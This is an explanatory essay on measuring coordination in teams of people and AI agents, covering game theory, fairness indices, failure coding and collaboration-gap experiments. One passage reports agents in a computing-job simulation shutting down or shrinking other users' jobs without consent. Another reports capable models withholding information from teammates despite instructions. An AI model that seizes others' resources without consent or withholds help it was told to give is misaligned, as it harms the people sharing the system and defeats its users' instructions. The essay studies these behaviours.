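# Coordination in groups of people and AI systems: how it differs from individual capability, and how to measure it

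## Coordination, cooperation and individual capability

Coordination means managing the dependencies between several agents' activities so that their actions fit together. An agent here is a person or a language model (the kind of AI system that underlies chatbots) that can take actions and send messages. Two people carrying a sofa down a staircase have to coordinate, and so do programmers who edit the same code. Companies now give work to groups of AI agents, which divide up a task, message one another and merge the results.

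Economists, psychologists and organisation theorists have long studied coordination among people. The question is newer for AI, and it arises from how developers test these systems. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe that developers build and test today's systems in isolation, even though the systems will soon interact with each other. This would be harmless if a system's score on solo tests predicted how well a group containing it would perform. Some experiments suggest that solo scores predict group performance poorly, and others that they predict it fairly well. Part of the disagreement is about what the terms mean.

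### Individual capability

Individual capability is how well one person or AI system performs tasks alone. Researchers usually measure it in AI systems with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for marking each attempt as a success or failure. The system attempts each task by itself, and its score is the percentage of tasks it completes successfully.

A solo score can fail to predict group results simply because it measures solo ability poorly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, many models may have trained on data from the benchmarks that evaluators later use, and results depend heavily on the particular examples and on the prompt.

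Researchers also use different measures of individual capability when comparing it with coordination. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) compares models by size. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, vary how much reasoning a model does before it answers. A large old model can be less capable than a small new one, so a finding that size does not predict coordination is weaker evidence about capability than the same finding about benchmark scores.

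### Coordination

The definition of coordination as managing dependencies comes from Malone and Crowston's 1994 survey, *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, which drew on computer science, economics, linguistics, organisation theory and psychology. If no activity depends on another, there is nothing to coordinate. Ten clerks who each sort their own pile of letters need no coordination until they have to share a stamp. Malone and Crowston proposed listing the kinds of dependency and the ways people or machines manage each one.

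| Dependency between activities | Example | Ways of managing it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | Three workers need one machine | First come, first served; fixed time slots; a manager's decision; bidding |
| Prerequisite | One step must finish before another starts | Notification, sequencing, tracking |
| Usability | A part must suit whoever assembles it | Standards, asking the users, designing both steps together |
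| Simultaneity | Two steps must happen at the same moment | Scheduling, synchronisation |
| Task and subtask | A large goal must break down into pieces | Choosing goals, splitting up the task |

Much of the right-hand column consists of rules rather than skills. A queue for the machine works regardless of how capable the workers are. Noticing the dependency and choosing a rule that suits it still takes skill.

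Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) adopt this definition in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* and quantify one aspect of it, the time gap between two dependent actions. In their simulated survival world, two agents may have to strike a rock in the same step (a gap of zero), one may start a job that the other must finish within a short window, or one may gather wood that another uses to make a pickaxe much later. The language models they tested did better at handovers than at simultaneous actions, since a handover allows some slack in timing.

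Some researchers use "coordination" for a process, and others for a capability. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tests pairs of coding agents, defines it as the capability to act and communicate in accordance with others. A group can also reach a well-coordinated result by luck, without either the process or the capability. One success is therefore weak evidence of either unless the experimenter knows how often chance alone would produce it.

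### Cooperation, and two problems that are not about matching

Cooperation means acting for the benefit of others or of the group, whether or not it costs the actor anything. It concerns whom an action serves, where coordination concerns whether actions fit. A colleague who kindly rewrites the same file that you are rewriting is cooperating with you and coordinating badly. (Usage varies here as well. Malone and Crowston say that cooperation usually implies shared goals, and they treat it as one form of coordination.)

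The difference is clearest in a social dilemma, where each agent does better by not helping, although all would do better if everyone helped. Suppose helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Each cell below gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | Player 2 helps | Player 2 does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 helps** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 does not help** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

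Each player gains 1 by not helping, whatever the other does. Two excellent reasoners who care only about their own payoffs therefore end up with 0 each, although they would get 2 each if both helped. Both understand the game, so changing the outcome would take a different motive or a different payoff, such as a penalty for not helping. Hammond and colleagues classify such failures as conflict, where agents have different goals, and reserve the term miscoordination for agents who share a goal but fail to achieve it. They add that conflict may get worse as AI systems become more capable.

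If helping reduces the helper's payoff by 0 instead of 1, a player's own payoff no longer depends on whether that player helps, but the group still gains 3 from every act of help. Yadav and colleagues studied this kind of help in an experiment. They told the models to maximise the group's revenue, but several capable models still withheld information. To an observer, unwillingness to help can therefore look much like inability to coordinate.

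A different problem arises when members of a team hold different facts. Suppose a program has four files, exactly one of them contains a bug, and each of three agents has checked a different file and found it clean. Even with perfect reasoning, an agent working alone can rule out only one file, so it has a one in three chance of guessing right. If two agents pool what they know, the chance rises to one in two, and if all three do, they are certain to find the bug. The agents all want the same thing and lose nothing by helping one another. In a harder version, which psychologists call a hidden profile, the facts that everyone already has favour the wrong option. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) makes the general point that a stronger reasoner makes better use of the evidence it receives but cannot infer constraints that never become jointly available.

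### The matching game

Two players can fail to coordinate even when neither has a selfish motive and neither is missing any facts. In one example, each player names heads or tails without talking to the other. Both win a prize of 1 if they name the same side, and neither wins anything otherwise.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: tails** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

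Game theorists look in such a table for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone. This game has two obvious ones, both players choosing heads or both choosing tails, and they are equally good. Even a player who reasons perfectly can conclude only that they should match the other player's choice, which they can't predict because the other player faces the same problem.

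Let player 1 name heads with probability $p$ and player 2 with probability $q$. They match with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

If both toss a fair coin, this is 1/2. If player 2 tosses a coin ($q = 1/2$), the expression equals 1/2 for every value of $p$, so player 1 cannot improve the odds. Two players who both toss coins are therefore also in equilibrium. Larger groups do worse. When $n$ players all toss coins, they agree with probability $2^{1-n}$, which is 1/4 for three players and 1/512 for ten. Having more options also lowers the odds. When two players each pick a number from 1 to 100, only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs match.

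A good objection is that the players may not talk, whereas AI agents can exchange messages very quickly. Hammond and colleagues grant that agents with the same preferences and a message channel can solve the game at once, since one announces its choice, the others follow, and nobody has a reason to lie. They think the problem will persist where decisions take a split second, where messaging uses too many resources, and where agents fail to notice that they need to coordinate. Evidence from coding agents bears on the last case. A channel helps only agents who know what to say and when. Khatua and colleagues gave pairs of coding agents a channel, and the messages reduced clashes between the two agents' code without raising the share of tasks that the pairs completed.

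### Focal points

People do much better at the matching game than coin-tossers. The economist Thomas Schelling tried it on acquaintances for a book that first appeared in 1960. Of the 42 people whose answers Schelling (1980) reports, 36 said heads and 6 said tails. Draw two of them at random and the chance that they agree is

$$\frac{36 \times 35 + 6 \times 5}{42 \times 41} \approx 0.75,$$

against 0.5 for coins. Asked where in New York to meet a stranger who faced the same question, more than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them chose noon.

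Schelling called such an answer a focal point, an option that stands out so clearly that each person expects the other to expect it. The payoffs don't distinguish it from the other options. The cue may come from precedent, symmetry, a label, or what the players know about each other, and it must be unique to work. When Schelling asked people to choose a meeting place on a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one. Logic gives some reason to prefer the single house, but Schelling thought imagination mattered as much.

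His samples were small and, by his own account, unscientific. Later researchers have widely replicated the results, according to *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*. But when Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) made the two players' prizes even slightly unequal in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, the labels became much less effective and players often failed to coordinate.

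If shared background selects the convention, equally able people with different backgrounds should get different results. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) illustrates this with two imaginary islands where people meet in pairs and choose to be friendly or aggressive. Against a friendly player, being friendly earns 50 and being aggressive earns 40; against an aggressive player, being friendly earns 0 and being aggressive earns 20. Each player therefore does best by doing what he expects the other to do. One island has settled into friendliness and the other into aggression. If only one person on the aggressive island switches to being friendly, he cuts his own payoff from 20 to 0. The inhabitants of both islands are equally rational, so an ability test would show no difference between them.

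Hammond and colleagues tested something similar with AI. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as in the US, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. Pairs of models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. Forty scenes is a small sample, but the gap is far too wide to be chance. The specialised pair did worse because each model had learned a good convention that the other did not have.

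Newer models have plenty of shared background, which is evident in how well they coordinate. Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models matching questions from earlier human experiments, and the models often did as well as people or better. They did worse than people when the answer that stands out depends on subtle cultural knowledge. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans closed that gap, while more reasoning did not reliably help and sometimes hurt. One model's long deliberations often ended in picking the first option on the list, which could not work as a convention because the experimenters had shuffled the order.

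Copies of a single model share even more. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, copies played one-shot games in pairs, without messages, and mostly scored above what equilibrium play would give them (the Nash baseline). Some did worse in games where the players had to choose differently, presumably because agents that think alike tend to make the same choice. Results were much poorer in teams. Schelling's reply to the coin-tossers therefore works for AI as well, though success depends on similarity between the players, which no solo test measures.

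### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that strong models do not make strong teams may mean that individual scores do not predict group results at all, that they predict them only in part, or that raising individual scores does not raise group results. Each of these readings needs its own evidence.

Yadav and colleagues report a correlation of 0.16 between Arena ratings and group performance across eight models from 2025. Eight models are too few to show that the ratings don't predict group performance, which would require a correlation close to zero across many models. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.61 to 0.78, so the relationship could be strong in either direction. Estimating the correlation to within 0.2 would take roughly a hundred models. The data do show that a stronger model can do worse in a group. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the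 best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%.

If individual capability partly predicts group performance, the correlation between them should be clearly above zero and clearly below the ceiling that measurement noise imposes. Tessera and colleagues report separate scores for ordinary tasks and coordination tasks. They stress that GPT-5.4 came second of 13 models on ordinary tasks in the hardest setting, with 11.8% of the available reward, but scored only 4.2% on coordination. Across all 13 models, the two scores correlate at about 0.71, with an interval from 0.26 to 0.91, so one score accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Both scores come from the same team games, so this is not a true comparison of solo with group performance, but the correlation fits partial prediction much better than no prediction.

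Measurement noise limits how strongly two tests can correlate. If scores from repeated runs of a solo test correlate at 0.9 and those from a group test at only 0.5, the highest correlation to expect between the two tests is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.5} \approx 0.67$, even if a single ability determines both. Anyone who takes an imperfect correlation as proof of a separate ability should first report how stable the group score is.

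Testing the claim about change requires an experiment in which the model improves and everything else stays the same. Comparing different models is not enough. Suppose developer A's old and new models score 60 and 70 alone and 40 and 50 in groups, while developer B's score 70 and 80 alone and 30 and 40 in groups. The correlation between individual and group scores across the four models is zero, even though each developer's new model scores 10 points higher than its old one both alone and in groups. *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* (2025) comes closer to the required experiment by following 41 models from the Qwen and LLaMA families through successive releases and sizes. However, it measures coordination by the accuracy of answers to 198 questions about four coordination games, which is different from measuring how well models work in a team.

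The conclusion also depends on whether the group result is the team's score or the gap between the team and solo scores. If a model's solo score rises from 40 to 80 while its team score rises from 30 to 50, the team has improved by 20 points, but the gap has grown from 10 points to 30.

*PACE* (2026) gives a rule for how much computation a single agent should use when it is compared with a team. The agent should use no more than the team if the comparison is meant to show that teamwork fails, and at least as much if it is meant to show that teamwork helps. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), a study of 260 set-ups, the benefit of adding agents shrank once a single agent could already solve about 45% of the tasks. *PACE* cautions that high and low solo scores tend to come from different benchmarks, so the apparent effect of ability may partly be an effect of the kind of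 task.

### Three views of where coordination comes from

Tessera and colleagues hold that coordination is a separate ability, a bottleneck for AI agents distinct from what they can do alone.

The rival view, that coordination comes as a by-product of general capability, has some support. Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), groups built from several strong models succeeded at a shared task on which a small model largely failed.

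A third view is that group results depend mostly on rules for who sees which information, who reports it, who checks it and who decides. Han offers evidence for this view but does not fully endorse it. In Han's experiments, good rules helped when they fixed problems in how a group gathered and checked information, but they lost their advantage when a stronger model could do the same work directly.

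Han's experiments also suggest a way to test these views against each other. Researchers could give a group a stronger model while keeping its rules fixed, then change the rules while keeping the model fixed. If coordination comes with capability, the stronger model should improve it more than the change in rules does. If coordination depends on rules, a weak model under good rules should coordinate better than a strong one under bad rules. If it is a separate ability, two models with equal solo scores should continue to differ as teammates when the rules change.

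## Scoring a group by its results, its process and its interdependence

To test these views, researchers need a way to score a group. Many compare the group with one agent that does the same work alone. They can also score the group directly, by what it achieves, how its members deal with one another, or how closely their behaviour is linked. The same group can score well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

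### The share of the best achievable outcome

The simplest way to score results is to divide what the group achieved by the best possible result. If the best plan for a shared machine finishes jobs worth 200 and the group finishes jobs worth 60, the group scores 30%. For costs, the score is the lowest possible cost divided by the group's cost.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used this score for agents that work for different people. In one of its simulations, 4 to 16 researchers each ask an agent to run a queue of jobs overnight, but their shared computing budget is too small to run every job. Each job has a set value, so the experimenters could calculate the best plan exactly. Teams whose agents could message one another reached 30% of the optimum with Claude Opus 5 and 12% with Claude Sonnet 5.

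A low share shows that the group lost value without showing why. It need not mean that anyone made a mistake.

### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the cost of a game's worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. Roughgarden (2007), in *Routing Games*, explains it with an example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Drivers travel from a suburb to a station by one of two roads. The long, wide road always takes an hour. The short, narrow one takes $x$ hours, where $x$ is the fraction of drivers who use it.

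The narrow road never takes more than an hour, so every selfish driver chooses it. Then $x = 1$ and everyone travels for an hour. If a planner sent only a fraction $x$ of the drivers down the narrow road, the average time would be

$$x \cdot x + (1-x) \cdot 1 = x^2 - x + 1.$$

The average travel time is lowest at $x = 1/2$, where it equals 3/4 of an hour. Half the drivers take an hour and the others take 30 minutes. The price of anarchy is $1 / 0.75 = 4/3$, so the selfish drivers achieve 75% of the optimum even though none of them makes a mistake. A driver who switches to the long road saves no time, because only the drivers who stay on the narrow road benefit.

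The price of anarchy is therefore a property of the game, not a measure of the players' skill. If selfish agents score 75% here, better reasoning will not raise their score, but a toll on the narrow road might. For agents instructed to minimise the average travel time, however, the missing 25% is a failure. It is also puzzling, because the first drivers to switch lose nothing, much like the agents in Yadav and colleagues' experiment who could help without losing anything.

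Roughgarden proves that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 on any road network if there are very many drivers and each road's travel time has the form $ax + b$. If travel times can rise ever more steeply with traffic, the ratio has no upper limit. For example, if the narrow road takes $x^{10}$ hours, selfish drivers still all use it and still need an hour. The best split sends about 79% of them down it, for an average of about 0.28 hours, which makes the ratio about 3.5. The limits for straight-line costs also assume that $a$ and $b$ are not negative. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) proves that without this assumption the ratio can be arbitrarily large even for two agents with two options each. This matters when fitting travel-time curves to real data, because the fitted constant may well be negative.

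With a few large players, the loss can come from bad coordination instead of selfishness. In another of Roughgarden's examples, four players each choose between a direct route and a detour. Their total travel time is 4 if all go direct and 10 if all take the detour. Every player would be better off if they all went direct, but when all are taking the detour, nobody gains by switching alone. They are stuck in a bad convention, as on Myerson's aggressive island.

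### When nobody can compute the optimum

In most real work, nobody knows the best achievable outcome. Yadav and colleagues could estimate it because their game is simple. Ten agents each have two open tasks, and a task takes two of the 20 rounds, one to request the missing information and one to submit. The team can therefore complete about $10 \times 2 \times 10 = 200$ tasks. A scripted team that requested everything it needed and answered every request averaged 204, slightly more than this estimate, because information spreads during the game and later tasks need fewer requests. Yadav and colleagues used 204 as the ceiling.

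Tessera and colleagues had no such policy for their survival world, so they divided by the sum of all the rewards on offer. On the hardest setting, the best language-model team earned 15.4% of that sum. A team of three of the researchers earned 22.1% in a single session that covered only 455 of the 10,000 steps. A good team can evidently earn more than 22%, but nobody knows how much more. The researchers also wrote a program with access to the whole state of the world, and they describe its score as a reference point, not an upper bound.

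If the optimum is unknown, reporting upper and lower bounds on a group's share of it is more honest than reporting one percentage. Suppose a group delivers 60, the best known plan delivers 80, and a calculation shows that no plan can deliver more than 120. The group's share is then between 50% and 75%. This uncertainty doesn't affect comparisons between groups on the same task, since their scores are all divided by the same optimum, but it does affect comparisons between tasks. For example, 15% in the survival world could be better than 30% in the job queue.

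### Who gets what

A total also hides how a group divides it. Two common measures of inequality are the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, and Jain's index, which Jain, Chiu and Hawe, in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation*, proposed for shared computer systems. If person $i$ of $n$ gets $x_i$ and the average is $\bar{x}$, they are

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2 n^2 \bar{x}}, \qquad J = \frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{n \sum_i x_i^2}.$$

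As a division approaches perfect equality, the Gini coefficient falls to 0 and the Jain index rises to 1. Here are four ways to divide 40 units among four people.

| Division | Gini | Jain |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 25, 5, 5, 5 | 0.375 | 0.57 |
| 20, 20, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In the last row, $J = 40^2 / (4 \times 40^2) = 0.25$. If $k$ of $n$ people share everything equally, Jain's index equals $k/n$. The Gini coefficient cannot exceed 0.75 in a group of four, although it is often described as running from 0 to 1.

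Neither measure depends on the size of the total, so a group in which everyone gets 1 unit scores as fair as one in which everyone gets 10. If everyone gets nothing, both formulas divide zero by zero. Paliskara and colleagues left such runs out of their fairness comparison.

When a team completes few tasks, chance alone can also make the distribution unequal. Yadav and colleagues report a Gini coefficient of 0.443 for teams of ten GPT-4.1-mini agents, by far the highest of the eight models they tested. Those teams completed only about 12 tasks per game. Assigning 12 tasks at random among ten equal agents gives an average Gini coefficient of 0.44, so the reported figure is not evidence that some agents did systematically better than others.

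A group can be efficient and unfair at once. If only the total counts, giving one person 100 units and three people nothing beats giving all four people 20 each. In the job-queue simulation, agents built on GPT and Qwen models shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did so. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them, so a developer who selected teams by their share of the optimum would be selecting for takeovers.

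Jain's index would not reliably reveal it either, because the index depends only on what each user ends up with, not on whether anyone agreed. An equal division is also not always the right target, because some users' jobs matter more than others', so Paliskara and colleagues also report the Jain index of the plan that maximises total value for comparison.

### Requests, messages and completed work

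Process measures describe what the members do during a task. Yadav and colleagues track the response rate, which is the percentage of requests that get a truthful answer. It can exceed 100% when agents also send unrequested information. They also count messages per completed task and measure the percentage of tasks that an agent submits once it has all the information.

| Team | Share of ceiling | Messages per task | Response rate | Ready tasks submitted |
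|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 3.1 | 108% | 99.8% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 4.4 | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 10.6 | 45% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 29.0 | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 24.0 | 77% | 11% |
| Scripted team | 100% | 7.7 | 100% | 100% |

The o3 team sent 29 messages per completed task. The ratio is high mainly because the team finished so few tasks. Multiplying by the number of completed tasks gives roughly 1,000 messages per game for o3 and roughly 1,600 for the scripted team. The o3 agents therefore sent fewer messages than perfect play requires, and the high ratio is not a reason for them to talk less. They left 40% of requests without a truthful answer and failed to submit more than half of the tasks that were ready.

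A low ratio doesn't prove that a team is efficient either, because a team that never asks for anything also sends few messages. The response rate can also mislead. GPT-4.1-mini agents answered 77% of requests, more than o3 or GPT-5-mini agents, but achieved the least. Process measures are poor substitutes for results, but they help locate a fault once the results show that there is one.

Sometimes the most informative process measure is whether an agent acts at all. In the job-queue simulation, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

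### Coding failures by hand

Message counts don't show whether a message was useful. To learn that, somebody has to read the transcripts and sort the failures into categories. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* for seven popular agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. Their list, MAST, has 14 types of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design (such as agents repeating steps), misalignment between agents (such as ignoring another agent's input), and faults in checking the work.

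Such a list is useful only if different readers apply it in the same way. The usual measure of agreement is kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often the coders agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders each mark a rare failure in 10% of transcripts. By chance alone they would agree on 82% of them ($0.1^2 + 0.9^2$), so if they actually agree on 91%, kappa is only 0.5.

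Cemri and colleagues report a high kappa of 0.88. Three coders reached it on 15 transcripts, in the final rounds of a process in which they discussed their disagreements and refined the definitions. On systems not used to develop the list, kappa was 0.79. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which uses a different list with four categories, reports how well three coders agreed on 536 failures before any reconciliation. Kappa was 0.57 for the exact set of categories and 0.37 for the hardest category, repeated or stalled progress. The coders agreed better on where a run had gone wrong than on why, and all three picked the same point in 74% of cases. The lists differ, so the comparison is rough, but agreement measured after discussion probably overstates the agreement a new reader would achieve.

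A list of failure types can also be incomplete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures reported on the code-hosting site GitHub and found that 63% were of types with no counterpart in MAST. But many of these arise when people build and maintain agentic workflows, and MAST makes finer distinctions than the paper does among failures that occur between agents.

The larger danger is to study only failures. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, classified the errors in 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer, then looked for the same errors in 500 debates that ended in a right one. They found at least one error in 91.2% of the successful debates. Faulty reasoning was equally common in both sets, at 35%, but a list of errors from the failed debates alone would have made it look like a cause of failure. Agents agreed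 too early in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones, and they stuck to a wrong framing of the problem in 60% and 8%. Some of this difference is true almost by definition, since a wrong final answer means that an error went uncorrected.

### Measuring interdependence

Another approach is to test whether agents' combined behaviour predicts something that their separate behaviour does not, without considering the content of their actions. This approach uses information theory, which measures information in bits. One bit is the amount of information needed to answer a question with two equally likely answers.

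Take the matching game, with two players who each toss a coin. Someone who sees only player 1's coin learns nothing about whether the players will match, and the same goes for player 2's coin. Someone who sees both knows the answer. The two coins together carry one bit about the outcome, and separately they carry none. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, call this synergistic information. (This is a weaker use of "synergy" than a group that outperforms its best member.) They split everything that two agents' behaviour reveals about an outcome into four parts:

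$$\text{total} = \text{redundant} + \text{unique to agent 1} + \text{unique to agent 2} + \text{synergistic}.$$

Information is redundant if it is available from either agent, as when both repeat the same forecast, and unique if it is available from only one, as when only one has a vote.

A high synergy value is evidence of good coordination only if the researcher chooses carefully what the behaviour should predict. The coin-tossers have the maximum synergistic information about the outcome, yet they are not coordinating at all. Two players who always say heads coordinate perfectly, but their outcome never varies, so there is nothing to predict and every part of the information is zero.

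In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl avoids the coin-tossing problem by testing whether a group's behaviour in one round predicts its behaviour in the next. Ten agents each name a number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. They can't send messages, don't know how many agents there are, and learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. Agents that think alike do badly. If the target is 100 and all ten say 15, the sum is 150. If they then all drop to 5, the sum is 50, and they can go back and forth for a long time. If only five of them drop to 5, the sum is 100.

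Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, 200 in each of three conditions: plain instructions, an invented personality for each agent, and a personality plus the instruction to think about what the other agents might do. One of the tests computes

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}),$$

where $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess, and $I$ is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If $S$ is positive, the group's error predicts the next error better than the ten separate guesses do when their contributions are added up. The test is severe on groups whose members behave alike, because it subtracts the same information ten times. Riedl also recomputed the measures on shuffled data, in which guesses were swapped between agents or shifted in time, to see how large they would be without real links between the agents.

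Taken together, the groups had a bias-corrected score above zero in all three conditions. But only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% threshold for significance, no more than chance would produce, so the test cannot identify which groups were interdependent. A second measure separated the conditions more clearly. Three agents' guesses jointly predicted the group's next error only when the agents had been told to think about the others.

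Yet that instruction did not significantly raise the success rate. Neither synergistic nor redundant information alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better ($p = 0.014$). Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs members who pursue the same goal and contribute different things. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single game. Riedl also warns that the link to performance is hard to establish because these properties develop alongside success.

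According to Riedl and Rosas, the theory also leaves the researcher to decide what counts as a part, what the parts should predict, and over what period. There are several competing definitions of redundant information. The full calculation becomes unmanageable with six or more agents, so Riedl worked with pairs and triplets.

### Groups that do well by keeping apart

Some groups get good results while barely interacting. Paliskara and colleagues simulated a fully booked clinic in which each patient's agent tries to get an urgent appointment, which means moving another patient to a new slot. Teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded in 81.0% of cases without a message channel and 69.5% with one. For four of the five models, teams without a channel did at least as well as teams with one.

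Process measures are misleading for a team whose agents send no messages. Its count of messages per completed task is zero, which looks perfectly efficient, and it has no response rate because its agents make no requests. It also can't commit some of the failures on Cemri and colleagues' list, such as ignoring another agent's input. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) therefore recommends reading each team's failure profile together with how much its agents communicated.

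People can coordinate well by working separately, as when programmers divide a project into separate files to remove a dependency they would otherwise have to manage. But a task that never had any dependencies cannot be used to measure coordination, however high the score. Tessera and colleagues checked for dependencies in their survival world with information-theoretic tests, which indicated that the agents' results did depend on one another. In the clinic, the agents could respond to each other's work without messages because they still shared a calendar and patient notes. The job-queue agents had no shared notes, and without a message channel their share of the optimum fell to 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

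## How much a model loses when it works with copies of itself

A direct way to measure what teamwork costs is to give one task to a model alone and then to a team of its copies. The copies have the same knowledge and skills, so a weak teammate can't explain a lower team score. The collaboration gap is the size of the drop, the solo score minus the score with a copy. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, divide the drop by the solo score and call the result the relative coordination cost:

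$$\text{relative coordination cost} = 1 - \frac{\text{team success rate}}{\text{solo success rate}}.$$

If a model succeeds on 80% of its tasks alone and 52% with copies of itself, the gap is 28 percentage points and the relative loss is $1 - 0.52/0.80 = 0.35$, or 35%.

The two measures can rank models differently. A weaker model that falls from 0.20 alone to 0.08 in a team has a gap of 0.12 but a relative loss of 0.60. The relative loss also becomes unstable when solo success is rare. If a model succeeds in three of 30 attempts alone and one of 30 in a team, its relative loss is 0.67, and one more team success would halve it.

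### Three versions of one maze

A team often differs from a solo agent in two ways at once: several agents have to work together, and each of them has only part of the information. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, designed an experiment that separates the two. They gave 32 models text mazes on a six-by-six grid, with walls in about 30% of the cells and a typical solution of 7 to 9 steps. Each model attempted the mazes in three conditions:

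1. One agent gets the full map.
2. One agent gets two copies of the map, each with question marks over about half of the cells. Together the copies show the whole maze.
3. Two agents running the same model get one of these partial copies each and have to talk their way to the goal.

In the third condition, both agents must agree on a move before it counts. They can make only one move at a time and have at most 50 messages. Stepping into a wall ends the game. Nobody tells the agents how to name cells or who should lead. Another model, GPT-4.1, reads the finished dialogue and extracts the agreed route. The researchers then check the route under many possible numbering schemes, so that a pair doesn't fail merely for counting rows from the bottom.

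Suppose a model scores 0.95 with the full map, 0.80 with the two partial maps (the middle condition) and 0.52 with a copy of itself. The total drop is 0.43, of which 0.15 comes from combining the maps and 0.28 from doing so with a copy. Without the middle condition, the whole 0.43 would look like a failure to collaborate, and the relative loss would be 0.45 instead of 0.35.

About half of the models were close to perfect with the full map. Splitting the map significantly hurt the performance of about a third of them, and almost all lost more when they had to work with a copy of themselves.

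Davidson and colleagues mainly score pairs on their progress, calculated as $(a-b)/a$, where $a$ is the length of the shortest route and $b$ is the remaining distance from the last valid position. A pair that stops two steps short in an eight-step maze scores 0.75. They also report how many mazes the pairs solved outright.

| Model, paired with a copy | Mean progress | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
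| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok-4 | 0.92 | 84% |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.85 | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Grok-3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.38 | 5% |

The choice of score changes the size of the gap considerably. OpenAI's o3 seems to have solved every maze it attempted alone, whether the map was full or split. Its relative loss when working with copies of itself is therefore 0.12 when scored by progress and 0.34 by mazes solved.

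Larger models and models that reason at length before answering tended to do better in pairs. Distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model, lost the most. Grok-3-mini did far better than Grok-3, so size alone does not explain the results.

Some of the scores are too low for reasons unrelated to collaboration. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 agents sometimes split up to explore separately. The instructions arguably allow this, but the grading program could not handle it. Cohere's Command models tended to declare success too early. GPT-5's few recorded failures came from an error in reading its routes.

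### How two good maze-solvers walk into a wall

One exchange between two Grok-3 agents shows how a pair can fail even when its members together have enough information. The first agent's map showed that the cell to the right of the start was open, and the second agent's map showed that the cell below the start was a wall.

The first agent named cells by row and then column, without saying so. In that notation, the open cell to the right of the start is (1, 2) and the wall below it is (2, 1). The agent also misread its own map and reported both cells as clear, although the second was hidden on that map. The second agent listed its walls by column and then row, so it reported the wall below the start as (1, 2). The first agent took this to mean that the cell on the right was blocked. It deferred to its partner's map, and the two agreed to move down, into the wall. The start at (1, 1) and the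 goal at (5, 5) are the same in either order, so comparing them did not expose the mistake.

As in the matching game, either order works if both agents use it, but copies of the same model did not always do so. A single agent with both partial maps can still misread them, but it never has to name a cell to another agent.

Stronger models often prevented the problem in their first message. In one example, o3 stated that row 0, column 0 was the top left corner, listed every cell it could see and asked for the cells it was missing. GPT-4.1-mini, by contrast, opened by suggesting that the two agents describe the area around the start.

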